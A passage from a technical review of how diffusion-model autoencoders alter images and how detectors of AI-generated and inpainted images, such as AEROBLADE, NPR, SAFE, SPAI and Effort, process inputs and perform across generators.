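| Autoencoder | Reduction per side (f) | Numbers per cell (c) | Colour values per stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 8 | 4 | 48 |
| FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| VA-VAE | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| DC-AE | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| DA-VAE | 32 | 128 | 24 |

Developers train the encoder and decoder together on photographs, before the diffusion model. Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *VIVAT*, describe the usual objective as a weighted sum of four penalties:

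L = λ₁ · L_rec + λ₂ · L_perc + λ₃ · L_adv + λ₄ · L_KL

L_rec is the squared difference between a photograph and its reconstruction. L_perc compares the two images' features in a pretrained network, so it measures visible similarity more than exact pixel agreement. L_adv comes from a GAN-style discriminator and penalises reconstructions that look artificial. L_KL keeps the latent values close to a standard normal distribution.

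Two decoders with identical layers can leave different artefacts if their loss terms were weighted differently in training. Novitskiy and colleagues obtained blurred reconstructions when L_KL had too much weight and a grid pattern when L_adv had too much.

To make a new image, the diffusion model denoises a latent grid and passes it to the decoder. Inpainting starts from a photograph, but the last step is the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, describe how the software combines two latent grids after each denoising step:

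z = m · z_gen + (1 − m) · z_photo

Here m is 1 in the cells the model should redraw and 0 elsewhere, z_gen is the model's output, and z_photo is the photograph's latent grid, noised to match the current step. The cells outside the edit keep the photograph's latent values, but the decoder must still turn them back into pixels.

This changes the unedited part of the photograph. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, the inpainting study described earlier, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu found that 43% of the total change in pixel values lay outside the edited region. Even when the edit did not touch a person's face, a face-recognition network scored the similarity of the original and decoded faces at 0.912, where 1 means identical.

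### Why the decoder removes sensor noise

A photograph x can be written as x = s + n, where s is the scene and n is the sensor noise. The latent grid z has room for most of the scene but very little of the noise, which differs at every pixel. A linear encoder that stores four numbers for 192 colour values could keep at most 4/192, or about 2%, of independent noise. With FLUX.1's 16 numbers, the limit would be about 8%. Real encoders are nonlinear and their cells share information, so these figures are only a rough guide.

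Many slightly different photographs have nearly the same latent grid, and the decoder has to produce one output for all of them. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 99 in one photograph and 101 in another, and both photographs have the same latent. An output of 100 has a squared error of 1 for each photograph, while an output of 101 has errors of 4 and 0, which average 2. Under squared error, the best output is always the average of the images compatible with the latent, E[x | z], and averaging cancels the noise.

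The law of total variance gives the size of the loss:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The first term on the right is the variance that the reconstruction keeps. The second is the variance among photographs with the same latent, which the decoder loses. Because z contains almost no information about the noise, nearly all the noise variance is in the second term. The same equation holds for each frequency separately, so a reconstruction should have less energy than the photograph wherever sensor noise dominates. Scene detail weakens as frequency increases while noise stays roughly constant, so the proportional loss should be greatest at the highest frequencies.

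The derivation assumes that squared error dominates the training objective, which is not quite true of modern VAEs. A discriminator rewards realistic texture, so a decoder may invent detail instead of averaging it away. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that sensor noise is still lost because perceptual penalties are largely insensitive to it and the latent grid is too small to encode it.

Measurements suggest that a VAE loses some high-frequency energy. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed real photographs through a VAE and fitted the power law for natural images to the spectra of the results. The exponent α rose from about 2.19 to 2.48, meaning that power fell more steeply with frequency, and the energy above 0.25 cycles per pixel dropped by about 37%.

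Missing noise can also help locate an edit when the rest of the picture still has its camera noise. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent with variance σ², the expected squared difference between them is 2σ², even on a blank wall. Wang and colleagues map the differences between each pixel and its eight neighbours, using a function that limits the influence of strong edges. Generated regions should appear as areas with unusually small differences, often with a sharp rise at the border. The paper's theorem assumes rather than proves that real regions vary more than generated ones. A clear sky also varies little, so the method combines the map with a network that recognises objects.

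### What detectors measure in an inpainted photograph

An inpainted photograph differs from the original in both its generated content and its decoded background. To separate the effects of these differences, Nebioglu and colleagues made versions of the same photographs and measured how often the detector Corvi2023 classified them as fake.

| Version of the photograph | Share called fake |
|---|---|
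| Original | 1% |
| Original passed through the autoencoder, with no generated content | 91% |
| Standard inpainting | 89% |
| Standard inpainting, with the generated content replaced by real content | 88% |

Corvi2023 flagged nearly every photograph that had passed through the autoencoder, and removing the generated content lowered the rate by only one point. On parts of the inpainted images, it was 94.9% accurate when it received only the unedited background and 74.7% accurate when it received only the edited region. The edited region therefore contains some evidence, but the detector relies more on the background.

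Results varied more among other detectors. DDA, which is trained on reconstructed photographs, flagged 94% of the photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder, C2P-CLIP flagged 68% and SPAI flagged 61%. Based on their published precision and recall, DDA flags about 3% of untouched photographs, C2P-CLIP about 27% and SPAI about 42%. The autoencoder therefore adds about 91 percentage points to DDA's rate but only about 19 to SPAI's.

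To find which stage changed the background, the study measured the distance between the background's spectrum and that of the original after each stage. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3% of the final distance, and the diffusion steps added only 1.6 points. A linear classifier given only the background's radial power spectrum distinguished inpainted images from real ones with an AUROC of 94.1%.

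When only the edited region carries decoder artefacts, as in the output of some ordinary editing tools, most detectors perform close to chance.

A high score from this kind of detector is evidence that a picture has passed through a decoder, but not that someone changed its content. The difference matters for a news photograph, for example, because a generative editor can redraw the whole frame while changing only a small detail. Labelling the reconstructed photographs "real", as the experiment does, is also a choice, because a detector built to find decoder marks is working correctly when it flags them.

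### Do decoders add or remove high frequencies?

Studies of high frequencies in decoded images use different references and examine different parts of the spectrum, so findings that appear to conflict can all be true of one image. Some studies find less high-frequency energy than in photographs, while some comparisons with JPEG photographs suggest more. Li and colleagues, who described spectral tail uplift, find a rise only at the extreme end of the spectrum.

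The loss appears when an analyst compares a photograph with its reconstruction. The 37% drop that Lin and colleagues measured is an average over the upper half of the frequency range, from 0.25 to 0.5 cycles per pixel.

A heavily compressed JPEG photograph is a much weaker reference. At JPEG quality 75, the standard table rounds the finest brightness coefficient in each block, C(7, 7), to a multiple of 50, so any value between −25 and 25 becomes zero. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of two brightness levels also has a standard deviation of two in each coefficient, so practically all of it disappears. An uncompressed image straight from a decoder keeps any weak texture the decoder produced. It can therefore have more energy at the finest frequencies than the JPEG photograph, even though the decoder removed detail from its own input. If the photographs were saved at high quality, they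 can have more energy than the decoder's image.

The rise at the end of the spectrum is measured from the minimum of the image's own curve to its last point, rather than against a photograph. For example, suppose that a reconstruction has 37% less energy than the photograph at 0.45 cycles per pixel, and that its curve then rises by 38% up to 0.5, about the same as in Stable Diffusion's VAE. A photograph with α = 2.19 loses about 21% over the same distance. The reconstruction then ends about 10% above the photograph, despite having less energy over most of the range.

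| Finding | Reference | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Decoders remove fine detail | The same photograph before reconstruction | Average over the upper half of the range |
| Decoded images have more fine detail than photographs | Photographs with strong JPEG compression | The finest patterns, which JPEG discards |
| Energy rises at the end | The image's own curve at slightly lower frequencies | The last part of the range |

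In *FIRE*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) conclude that diffusion models have most difficulty reconstructing the "mid-frequency" content of real images. Their predefined band runs from 40 to 120 steps from the centre of a 256 × 256 spectrum, or 0.16 to 0.47 cycles per pixel. It includes most of what Lin and colleagues call high frequency, so the two results largely agree despite the different names.

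Detectors do not necessarily use the frequency band in which the decoder causes the largest proportional loss. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with hybrids of real photographs and nearly identical versions regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. When a hybrid took its low frequencies from the regenerated version, the detector's score rose quickly as the cutoff increased, then levelled off at 0.25 cycles per pixel. The regenerated versions had also gone through some diffusion steps, so the decoder may not be responsible for everything the detector used.

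### Detection by reconstruction error

The decoder also provides a way to test an image directly. A generated image has already come out of a decoder, so passing it through the same autoencoder again should change it very little. A photograph should change more, because it contains noise and detail that the decoder cannot reproduce. If E is the encoder and D the decoder, a basic score is the distance

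Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

A small Δ suggests that the image is generated.

DIRE, an early method of this kind from 2023, uses the whole diffusion model. According to Chu and colleagues, it reconstructs the image by turning it into noise and denoising it again, and a separately trained classifier examines the difference between the reconstruction and the original.

AEROBLADE omits the diffusion steps and needs no training. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes a test that passes the image through three autoencoders, measures each reconstruction error and keeps the smallest:

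Δ_min = min over i of d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x)))

The distance d is LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a pretrained network. Generated images had consistently lower errors than real ones. The generating model's own autoencoder gave the lowest error, so the method can also suggest which model an image came from.

FIRE adds a second reconstruction. A network estimates which frequencies are hard to reconstruct and removes them from the image, giving a filtered version x_f. The detector computes the reconstruction errors of both versions, |D(E(x)) − x| and |D(E(x_f)) − x_f|, and passes the two error maps to a classifier. Removing these frequencies should change the error much more for a real photograph than for a generated image. Because FIRE uses only the autoencoder, developers can train the frequency filter and the classifier together.

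All three methods scored nearly perfectly on most generators when Chu and colleagues tested them on the DiffusionForensics dataset. Results elsewhere were much less consistent. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) cites tests by other groups in which DIRE's accuracy fell from 100% to 47%, and from 99% to 50%, on a different dataset.

One weakness is that reconstruction error also depends on how detailed the picture is. A blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose, so it reconstructs well and looks generated to the detector. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, tested AEROBLADE at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real images. The detector caught 56.8% of generated images in the GenImage dataset, but also flagged 48% of real photographs that had been mildly blurred and resaved.

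Pandey compared an image with its reconstruction in a different way, using the middle layers of the image encoder DINOv3. If φ(x) is the encoder's description of the image, the score is

s(x) = −log(1 − cos(φ(x), φ(D(E(x)))))

The score is high when the two descriptions are nearly the same. At the same threshold, it flagged only 5.5% of the blurred photographs, but it caught 43.6% of the generated images, fewer than AEROBLADE. Blurring moved the scores of real photographs slightly further from those of generated images, so blurring a generated image could keep it from being detected.

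### Why the method depends on the exact decoder

Pandey used the Synthbuster dataset, whose images come from known generators, to test how closely the decoder has to match. Pandey passed 200 images from each generator, and 200 real photographs of the same sizes, through a set of autoencoders. The table shows the percentage of generated images that the score detected with four of these autoencoders, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

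| Images from | Stable Diffusion 1 decoder | Fine-tuned version of that decoder | SDXL, version 0.9 | SDXL, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 16.0% | 95.0% | 41.0% | 15.5% |
| SDXL | 1.5% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 22.0% | 32.5% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Midjourney v5 | 41.5% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| Adobe Firefly | 4.0% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

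For the three Stable Diffusion models, the score is nearly perfect with the exact decoder and poor with a closely related one. The two SDXL decoder versions differ only slightly in their weights, yet the score detected 7% of the SDXL images with version 0.9 and all of them with the other version. Pandey had expected version 0.9 to work and identified the matching version only after it failed, so the SDXL result is less independent than those for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which matched Pandey's earlier predictions.

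Encoding a generated image x = D(z) and decoding it again, as D(E(x)), changes it little only if the encoder approximately recovers z and the same decoder is used again. A different decoder replaces the fine texture with its own, so the image changes roughly as much as a photograph would. Fine-tuning a decoder is enough to alter the texture it produces.

Detectors trained on reconstructed photographs have a similar but less strict limit. Duan trained one detector on reconstructions from Stable Diffusion's VAE, and it caught 97.3% of Stable Diffusion images, 16.8% of SDXL images and 35.3% of FLUX images. Another, trained on FLUX reconstructions, caught 98.3% of FLUX images, 57.9% of Stable Diffusion images and only 0.1% of SDXL images. The study was small, but the differences are far too large to be sampling error.

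Detection transferred better to other generators when Pandey trained a small classifier on DINOv3 features, using only photographs and their reconstructions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifier caught 87.5% of the fakes from eight generators in GenImage, including some generators that have no VAE. It caught more than 99% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion and 64.2% of those from the hardest generator. A trained classifier can apparently learn features that several generators share, whereas the untrained score measures only whether one autoencoder changes the image.

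### Diffusion decoders and models without a decoder

DALL·E 3 uses the same type of latent grid as Stable Diffusion but replaces the ordinary decoder with a small diffusion model that runs in two steps. OpenAI has released such a decoder, and Pandey expected it to identify DALL·E 3 images easily. It identified only 34.5% of them, slightly more than the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion decoder and an autoencoder from the FLUX family, which identified 32.5% each. The decoder adds random noise at each step, so even the correct one does not produce the same image twice, which may explain the weak result. OpenAI's image service may also use a different version from the one it released.

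Midjourney has not published its architecture. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion decoder gave almost as strong a signal on Midjourney images as on images from Stable Diffusion 2, which is consistent with a related decoder but does not prove one. None of the eight autoencoders tested matched Firefly. The best of them detected only 44.0% of images from DALL·E 2 and 41.5% from GLIDE, both of which generate pixels directly. A low reconstruction error under a known decoder can therefore be strong evidence that an image is generated, but a high error is little evidence that it is real.

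Decoders may also leave weaker marks when the latent stores more information. Nebioglu and colleagues measured how much four inpainting systems changed the background and how accurately the detector Corvi2023 separated their standard output from photographs. Its accuracy was 95.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 91.7% for SDXL, 88.2% for FLUX.1, which has 16 numbers per cell, and 54.8% for RePaint, which works on pixels and leaves the background unchanged. The correlation between accuracy and background change was 0.99, but it is based on only four systems, and the RePaint result has a large influence on it.

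Some recent text-to-image models have returned to generating pixels directly, but removing the decoder does not by itself restore fine detail. Lin and colleagues measured an α of 2.59 for DeCo, a pixel diffusion model, compared with 2.19 for photographs. DeCo's images have even less high-frequency energy than photographs that have passed through a VAE, so a steep spectrum does not show that a decoder was used.

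In a pixel model, further training can correct the shortage of high-frequency energy. When Lin and colleagues added a discriminator to DeCo's training, α fell to 2.24, close to the value for photographs. The same approach failed with two latent diffusion models, PixArt-α and SANA, whose decoders they left unchanged. The share of energy above 0.25 cycles per pixel went from 2.1% to 1.9% for PixArt-α and from 2.2% to 2.3% for SANA. To find out why, they compared small changes to PixArt-α's latent grid with small changes made directly to an image's pixels. After decoding, the latent changes produced 3.5 to 11 times less high-frequency change in the image than the pixel changes did.

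The decoder's spectral marks should therefore remain when someone fine-tunes a latent diffusion model on new subjects or styles but keeps the original decoder. The missing detail in pixel diffusion images is a less stable cue, because one round of further training can restore most of it.

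## What a detector does to an image before judging it

Most detectors are neural networks that accept only one image size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software has to crop or resize an image before the network can score it. Many detectors also transform the image to suppress its subject and bring out fine traces. The network cannot recover anything these steps remove.

### Cropping a face

A face-swap detector starts with the same steps as the swap, finding the face and aligning it to a standard position. The crop is usually a square about 1.3 times as wide as the face. This margin includes some hair, neck and background, so the crop contains the seam around the swapped face and the camera pixels beyond it, which a seam detector needs to compare with the swapped face.

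Software then resizes the crop, which can remove the marks of the swap. Suppose the face is 400 pixels wide in the frame, so that the crop is 520 pixels wide. Shrunk to 224 pixels, the crop can hold detail only up to

0.5 × 224 / 520 ≈ 0.215 cycles per pixel of the original frame

Resizing the crop removes detail above 0.215 cycles per original pixel. A face generated at 128 pixels has no detail above 0.16, so the resized crop still shows part of the gap, between 0.16 and 0.215. A face generated at 256 pixels lacks only the detail above 0.32, so the resized crop shows no trace of its gap. A blended strip 10 pixels wide shrinks to about four. If each new pixel averages the five or so original pixels it covers, the noise variance also falls to about a fifth on both sides of the seam.

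Crops of small faces have to be enlarged. A face 100 pixels wide gives a 130-pixel crop, and enlarging it to 224 pixels loses no detail but adds an interpolation pattern to both real and swapped faces.

### Resizing or cropping a whole image

For fully synthetic images, the software can either shrink the whole picture or crop a piece without resizing it. The table compares the two methods for square images and a 224-pixel input.

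| Width of the image | Highest frequency left after resizing (cycles per original pixel) | Share of the picture in a 224-pixel crop |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.44 | 77% |
| 512 | 0.22 | 19% |
| 1,024 | 0.11 | 4.8% |
| 2,048 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Shrinking a 1,024-pixel picture to 224 pixels removes everything above 0.109 cycles per pixel. That includes every spectral spot left by an eightfold enlargement, since the lowest lies at 0.125. If the software shrinks the picture without smoothing it first, the high frequencies fold back into the lower range and the spots appear in new places.

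Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization*, argue that upsampling and convolution make neighbouring pixels in generated images unusually similar, and that shrinking an image weakens this pattern by averaging the neighbours again. They trained one detector on random crops and others on resized images, then tested them on GenImage, whose pictures range from 128 to 1,024 pixels in width. The detector trained on crops did best, even when the test images had been resized. It scored about the same on a central crop, a random crop and the whole picture.

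A later test found a more limited benefit from cropping. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark AIGIBench in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, retrained 11 detectors and compared cropping with resizing at test time only. Cropping raised overall accuracy mainly because the detectors recognised more photographs as real. The share of fakes they caught often stayed the same or fell. Shrinking may smooth a photograph enough that a detector trained on fine traces classifies it as generated.

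A crop can also miss the evidence, for example when someone has edited only a corner of a large photograph. Mu and colleagues (2026) address this in *No Pixel Left Behind* with HiDA-Net, which covers the whole picture at its original resolution. It was more accurate than earlier methods, by more than 13% on the Chameleon dataset and by 8% on a new set of 50,568 images of up to 64 megapixels.

### High-pass filters and noise residuals

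A high-pass filter removes the gradual changes in brightness that make up most of a scene. A simple one combines three neighbouring pixels with the weights 1, −2 and 1. On an even slope of 100, 102 and 104 it gives 100 − 204 + 104 = 0, so the slope disappears. If noise raises the middle pixel to 103, the result is −2. When the noise in the three pixels is independent with variance σ², the output noise has variance 6σ², so the filter also amplifies the noise.

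Many detectors use the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), a set of 30 filters first developed to find messages hidden in images. Hu and colleagues apply all 30 to each colour channel, which gives 90 residual maps, and a small network reduces these to 32.

LOTA, a 2025 detector that *FiSeR* (2026) describes, isolates noise without a filter. In an 8-bit brightness value such as 118, which is 01110110 in binary, the digits on the left give the approximate brightness and those on the right change with small fluctuations. LOTA builds an image from the digits on the right, selects the most informative patches and passes them to a classifier.

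All of these inputs depend on intact fine noise and, for composited face forgeries, on the difference in noise between the face and its surroundings. *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects results for detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Among them, the noise detector by Luo and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 76.7% on seven other face datasets.

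### Neighbouring pixels in a 2 × 2 block

Neighbouring-pixel relationships (NPR) is a residual that targets upsampling. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, divide the image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, because most generators double their grid at each step. In each block they subtract the first pixel from all four:

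(w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) → (0, w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, w₄ − w₁)

If a detector subtracts the first pixel value in a block from every value in that block, a block copied by nearest-neighbour upsampling, such as 120, 120, 120, 120, becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. A block from a camera with the values 120, 123, 118, 121 becomes 0, 3, −2, 1.

Real generators rarely leave such clean zeros, because at least one convolution follows the upsampling. For example, if one row of the enlarged grid is 116, 116, 120, 120, 128, 128 and the convolution uses the weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the two middle values become 119 and 122. Their difference is 3, as large as in the camera block, but the neighbouring blocks determine it completely, since it equals (128 − 116)/4, whereas a camera adds random noise to every pixel. A single block is therefore no evidence either way, and the classifier has to learn patterns that recur across thousands of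 blocks. Tan and colleagues argue that such patterns persist because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

One detector is a small network trained on neighboring pixel relationship (NPR) residuals of images from a single GAN, ProGAN, showing only cars, cats, chairs and horses. It averaged 92.2% accuracy across 28 generators, compared with 79.8% for UnivFD, which uses features from a large pretrained model.

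Changing the reference pixel from the first to the second lowered accuracy on one group of eight generators from 92.5% to 87.5%. Both versions contain the same information, because the differences from one pixel determine the differences from any other. The gap may therefore reflect how much such results vary between training runs.

NPR relies on the relationships between adjacent pixels that a generator leaves in an image, and a face swap leaves little of this pattern to measure. Most of a swapped image comes from a camera, and warping the new face back into the frame recalculates the pixels that the generator produced. In the AIGIBench tests, NPR detected none of the fakes from three face-swapping methods, BlendFace, E4S and FaceSwap.

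### SAFE and the diagonal wavelet band

SAFE, the detector that Li, Jiang and colleagues built on their cropping experiment, uses a wavelet transform in place of NPR. The transform splits an image into four half-size pictures, one with the coarse content and three with horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. SAFE keeps only the diagonal one. In its simplest form, a block with a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower row gives

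(a − b − c + d) / 2

The camera block above gives (120 − 123 − 118 + 121)/2 = 0, because brightness rises by 3 from left to right in both rows. If the last pixel were 125, the result would be 2. This input is therefore zero for steady changes in brightness and for straight horizontal or vertical edges, and responds mostly to patterns that alternate like a chessboard.

SAFE and NPR use the same small network, with 1.44 million parameters, and the same ProGAN training images. Across 26 generators, SAFE was 96.7% accurate and NPR 89.6%, so the difference comes from how the images were prepared. Besides cropping and the wavelet transform, SAFE's training changes colours at random, rotates images by up to 180 degrees and covers up to 75% of some images with small black squares. Each of these three changes improved accuracy separately.

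On images from the newer generators FLUX, PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3, SAFE reached 99.4% and NPR 79.0%. The photographs in this test came from the COCO collection, so differences in file format or compression may have contributed to SAFE's near-perfect score. In the AIGIBench tests, SAFE caught only 0.8% of BlendFace fakes.

Li, Jiang and colleagues also tested SAFE on portraits and animal pictures from an online platform with about 9 million uploads a day. It found about 135,000 fakes a day when the threshold was set so that 95% of flagged images were generated. That was 46% more than the platform's previous detector, which used Fourier spectra. When the threshold was set for 99% instead, SAFE found only about 15,000 a day, so reducing false alarms meant missing many more fakes.

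### Spectra as inputs

A detector can also receive the frequency spectrum itself. Roy and Minu, whose spectrum classifier reached about 85% accuracy on recent generators, shrink each image to 224 pixels and convert it to greyscale with the weights 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. They then compute the Fourier transform, move zero frequency to the centre and take

log(1 + |F(u, v)|)

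The logarithm makes weak patterns visible to the network. In a 224-pixel image with an average brightness of 120, the zero-frequency entry is about 6 million, while a ripple with an amplitude of one brightness level produces an entry of about 25,000, or 0.4% as much. Their logarithms are 15.6 and 10.1. Finally, the software scales the spectrum to the range from 0 to 1.

Roy and Minu tried three additions to the network that processes the spectrum. The best raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.5%, but repeated runs of the unmodified network ranged from 84.0% to 85.4%, so the additions made little difference. Resizing may limit accuracy more, because it removes most of a large picture's spectrum before the transform.

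F3-Net, a face-forgery detector from 2020, uses the DCT in two ways. One branch separates the image into low, middle and high frequencies and turns each band back into a picture:

yᵢ = DCT⁻¹( DCT(x) · (bᵢ + cᵢ) )

Here bᵢ is a fixed mask that selects one band, and cᵢ is a correction that the network learns. The other branch moves a small window across the face, applies the DCT at each position and records the logarithm of the energy in each band, which shows where the balance of frequencies changes. F3-Net relies on the face crop preserving this balance. In the results that Yan, Wang and colleagues collected, F3-Net's AUROC averaged 74.3% over the seven unfamiliar face datasets.

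FreqNet returns to the pixel grid after filtering. It computes the Fourier transform, removes the low frequencies with a mask M and transforms back:

x_high = F⁻¹( F(x) · M )

FreqNet filters an image to keep its fine detail, then repeats the filtering on the network's internal features so that later layers also have to use it. On AIGIBench, FreqNet caught 95.5% of images from StyleGAN-XL but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the photographs in the same test. It caught only 0.3% of BlendFace fakes.

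Generators differ in their exact spectra, which is a difficulty for all spectral inputs. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection Based on Fractal Self-Similarity in the Spectrum* (2025) proposes comparing parts of the spectrum with each other. The filters that follow zero insertion strengthen or weaken each of the four copies of the spectrum differently, so the values vary between generators, but the resemblance among the copies is more stable. The method depends on that resemblance, and it is doubtful that resizing preserves it.

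### Gradients of another network

LGrad passes the image through a network M that was trained for another purpose and then computes how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

G = ∂M(x) / ∂x

LGrad's detector takes a gradient image as input, the same size as the original. The gradient is large at pixels that strongly affect the model M, often along edges and in fine texture, and it contains less of the original's colour and shading. LGrad therefore depends on the image having fine texture that M responds to.

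LGrad's input takes much more computation than a simple subtraction. Li, Jiang and colleagues count about 51 billion operations per image for LGrad and 2.3 billion for NPR. In the AIGIBench tests, LGrad detected 74.1% of StyleGAN-XL images but only 2.4% of BlendFace fakes. It wrongly flagged 15.9% of the photographs in the StyleGAN-XL test and 19.1% in the BlendFace test.

### Busy and flat patches

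PatchCraft compares parts of the same picture. In a photograph, the same sensor and software produce the fine noise of a flat wall and of a leafy tree. A generator often makes flat areas too smooth and has trouble reproducing complicated texture, so the relationship between the two differs. Hu and colleagues use the same selection step in their own detector, S²F-Net:

1. Cut many small patches from random positions in the image.
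2. Give each patch a texture score by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels in the horizontal, vertical and both diagonal directions.
3. Sort the patches by score.
4. Assemble the highest-scoring patches into one picture and the lowest-scoring ones into another.
5. Apply the SRM filters to both pictures and compare the results.

In the NPR example, the copied block scores 0 and the camera block scores 16, the sum of its horizontal differences (6), vertical differences (4) and diagonal differences (1 and 5).

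The method needs the fine noise of both flat and busy areas, so it should work less well on a picture that has only one kind of area, such as a close-up of gravel. PatchCraft was 93.0% accurate on the images from FLUX, PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3. S²F-Net adds filters that learn which frequencies to strengthen in each of the two pictures, and averaged 90.5% over 17 kinds of generator.

### How much content remains

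These transforms suppress the subject of a picture without fully removing it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Features*, show that objects remain recognisable after high-pass filtering and in NPR residuals. They also trained a network to name the objects in images that had been cut into patches and shuffled. It still learned with patches of only 2 × 2 pixels, although more slowly and less accurately. A detector given such inputs could therefore still learn to associate a certain subject with the fakes in its training data.

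Their own method replaces every brightness value v with

φ(v) = v − 256 · round(v / 256, 2)

where the rounding is to two decimal places. The camera values 120, 123, 118 and 121 become −0.32, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.68. The order of the values has changed, since 118 now lies above 120, and a gentle slope turns into a jagged line. But equal pixels remain equal, so a copied block is still uniform.

A network trained on ProGAN images with this input averaged about 98% accuracy on nine other GANs, 4.7 points higher than NPR. Accuracy was about the same when each brightness level got a random new value, drawn separately for each image and colour channel, so the exact formula matters little. The gain appears to come from breaking up smooth areas while preserving which pixels are equal. The method probably needs exact pixel values, because changing a pixel by one level shifts its new value by at least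 1 in a range only about 2.56 wide.

### SPAI and the spectrum of real images

*Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning* (Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPAI, a detector that models the spectra of photographs, which should change less than the artefacts of successive generators. SPAI starts with a network trained only on real images. A mask removes either the low or the high frequencies of each image, and the network learns to restore them. The boundary between the two lies 16 steps from the centre of the spectrum, or 0.07 cycles per pixel in a 224-pixel patch, so the low part contains 1.6% of all frequencies.

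To judge an image, SPAI gives this network three versions of each patch: the original, the low frequencies and the high frequencies. It then measures how similar the network's internal descriptions of them are, using

λ(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

which equals 1 when two descriptions point in the same direction. For a photograph, the network should infer the missing frequencies well, so the three descriptions should agree more closely than for a generated image. SPAI records the mean and spread of the three similarities at each of the network's 12 layers, 72 numbers in all. It adds a summary of the patch's content, because a poor match at high frequencies means little if the patch shows only sky.

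SPAI processes the picture at its original size in 224-pixel patches and learns how much weight to give each patch. A 12-megapixel photograph (4,000 × 3,000 pixels) contains 221 complete patches. The computation needed to combine them grows in proportion to their number, whereas an ordinary transformer's attention computation would grow with the square of the picture's size if it processed the whole picture at once.

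On 13 recent generators, SPAI's AUROC was 5.5 points higher than the best earlier method's. SPAI needs the whole spectrum of the original file, including the highest frequencies. It also depends on real photographs continuing to have similar spectra, which is less certain now that phone cameras use generative enhancement. The network that restores frequencies learned only from photographs, but SPAI still relies on known fakes because its later parts were trained on 180,000 images from one latent diffusion model and as many real ones.

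### Features from large pretrained models

UnivFD uses CLIP, a large network from OpenAI that learned to match pictures with their captions. The detector leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a final linear layer:

score = sigmoid(w · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is CLIP's description of the image, w and b are the trained weights, and the sigmoid function converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. With so few trainable weights, the detector has little capacity to memorise one generator's artefacts.

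The commonly used version of CLIP divides a 224-pixel input into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. It converts the 588 colour values in each patch into 1,024 numbers, which is enough to hold all the patch's fine detail. But CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and sensor noise is irrelevant to that task. Subject, style and composition matter much more, and they survive resizing. If the fakes in a detector's training set look more polished than the photographs or show different things, the detector's linear layer can use that difference to tell them apart.

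UnivFD's features reflect low-level traces as well as content. In the hybrid-image experiment described earlier, a broadly similar detector used evidence up to about 0.25 cycles per pixel. A 224-pixel crop keeps that whole range, but shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to 224 pixels keeps less than half of it.

In Yan and colleagues' comparison, UnivFD was 81.4% accurate on 19 sets of older generated images but only 53.1% accurate, close to guessing, on images from FLUX, PixArt and Stable Diffusion 3. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to UnivFD's reliance on visible content, which becomes more realistic with each generation of models.

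Training all the weights creates a different problem. Yan, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary detector quickly learns the few kinds of fake in its training set, then classifies everything else as real. They also found that CLIP's features needed 160 independent directions to account for 90% of their variation on face images before training, and 57 after training all the weights, so much of what CLIP had learned was gone.

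Their detector, Effort, changes only a small part of each weight matrix W. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Effort freezes the strong components and trains the weak ones. Two penalties keep the trained components at right angles to the frozen ones and preserve their overall strength. On synthetic images, the best setting trained one of the 1,024 components in each matrix, or 0.19 million parameters in a model of about 300 million. After training, the features still varied in 159 directions.

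Effort was 95.2% accurate on the 19 sets, compared with 81.4% for UnivFD. A version trained on FaceForensics++ averaged 91.7% AUROC on the seven face datasets. The two versions were trained separately, and each depends on the fakes it was trained on. The face version usually rates fully generated faces as more authentic than photographs, as the RedFace results showed.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, demonstrated this dependence with DINOv3, a large model trained on images without captions. They adapted one version with photographs rebuilt by a VAE and another with photographs degraded by software and then restored by a GAN. The VAE version did better on diffusion images and the GAN version did better on GAN images. A single detector trained on both kinds of photograph did not combine these strengths, and on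 several test sets it was noticeably weaker than the better of the two versions.

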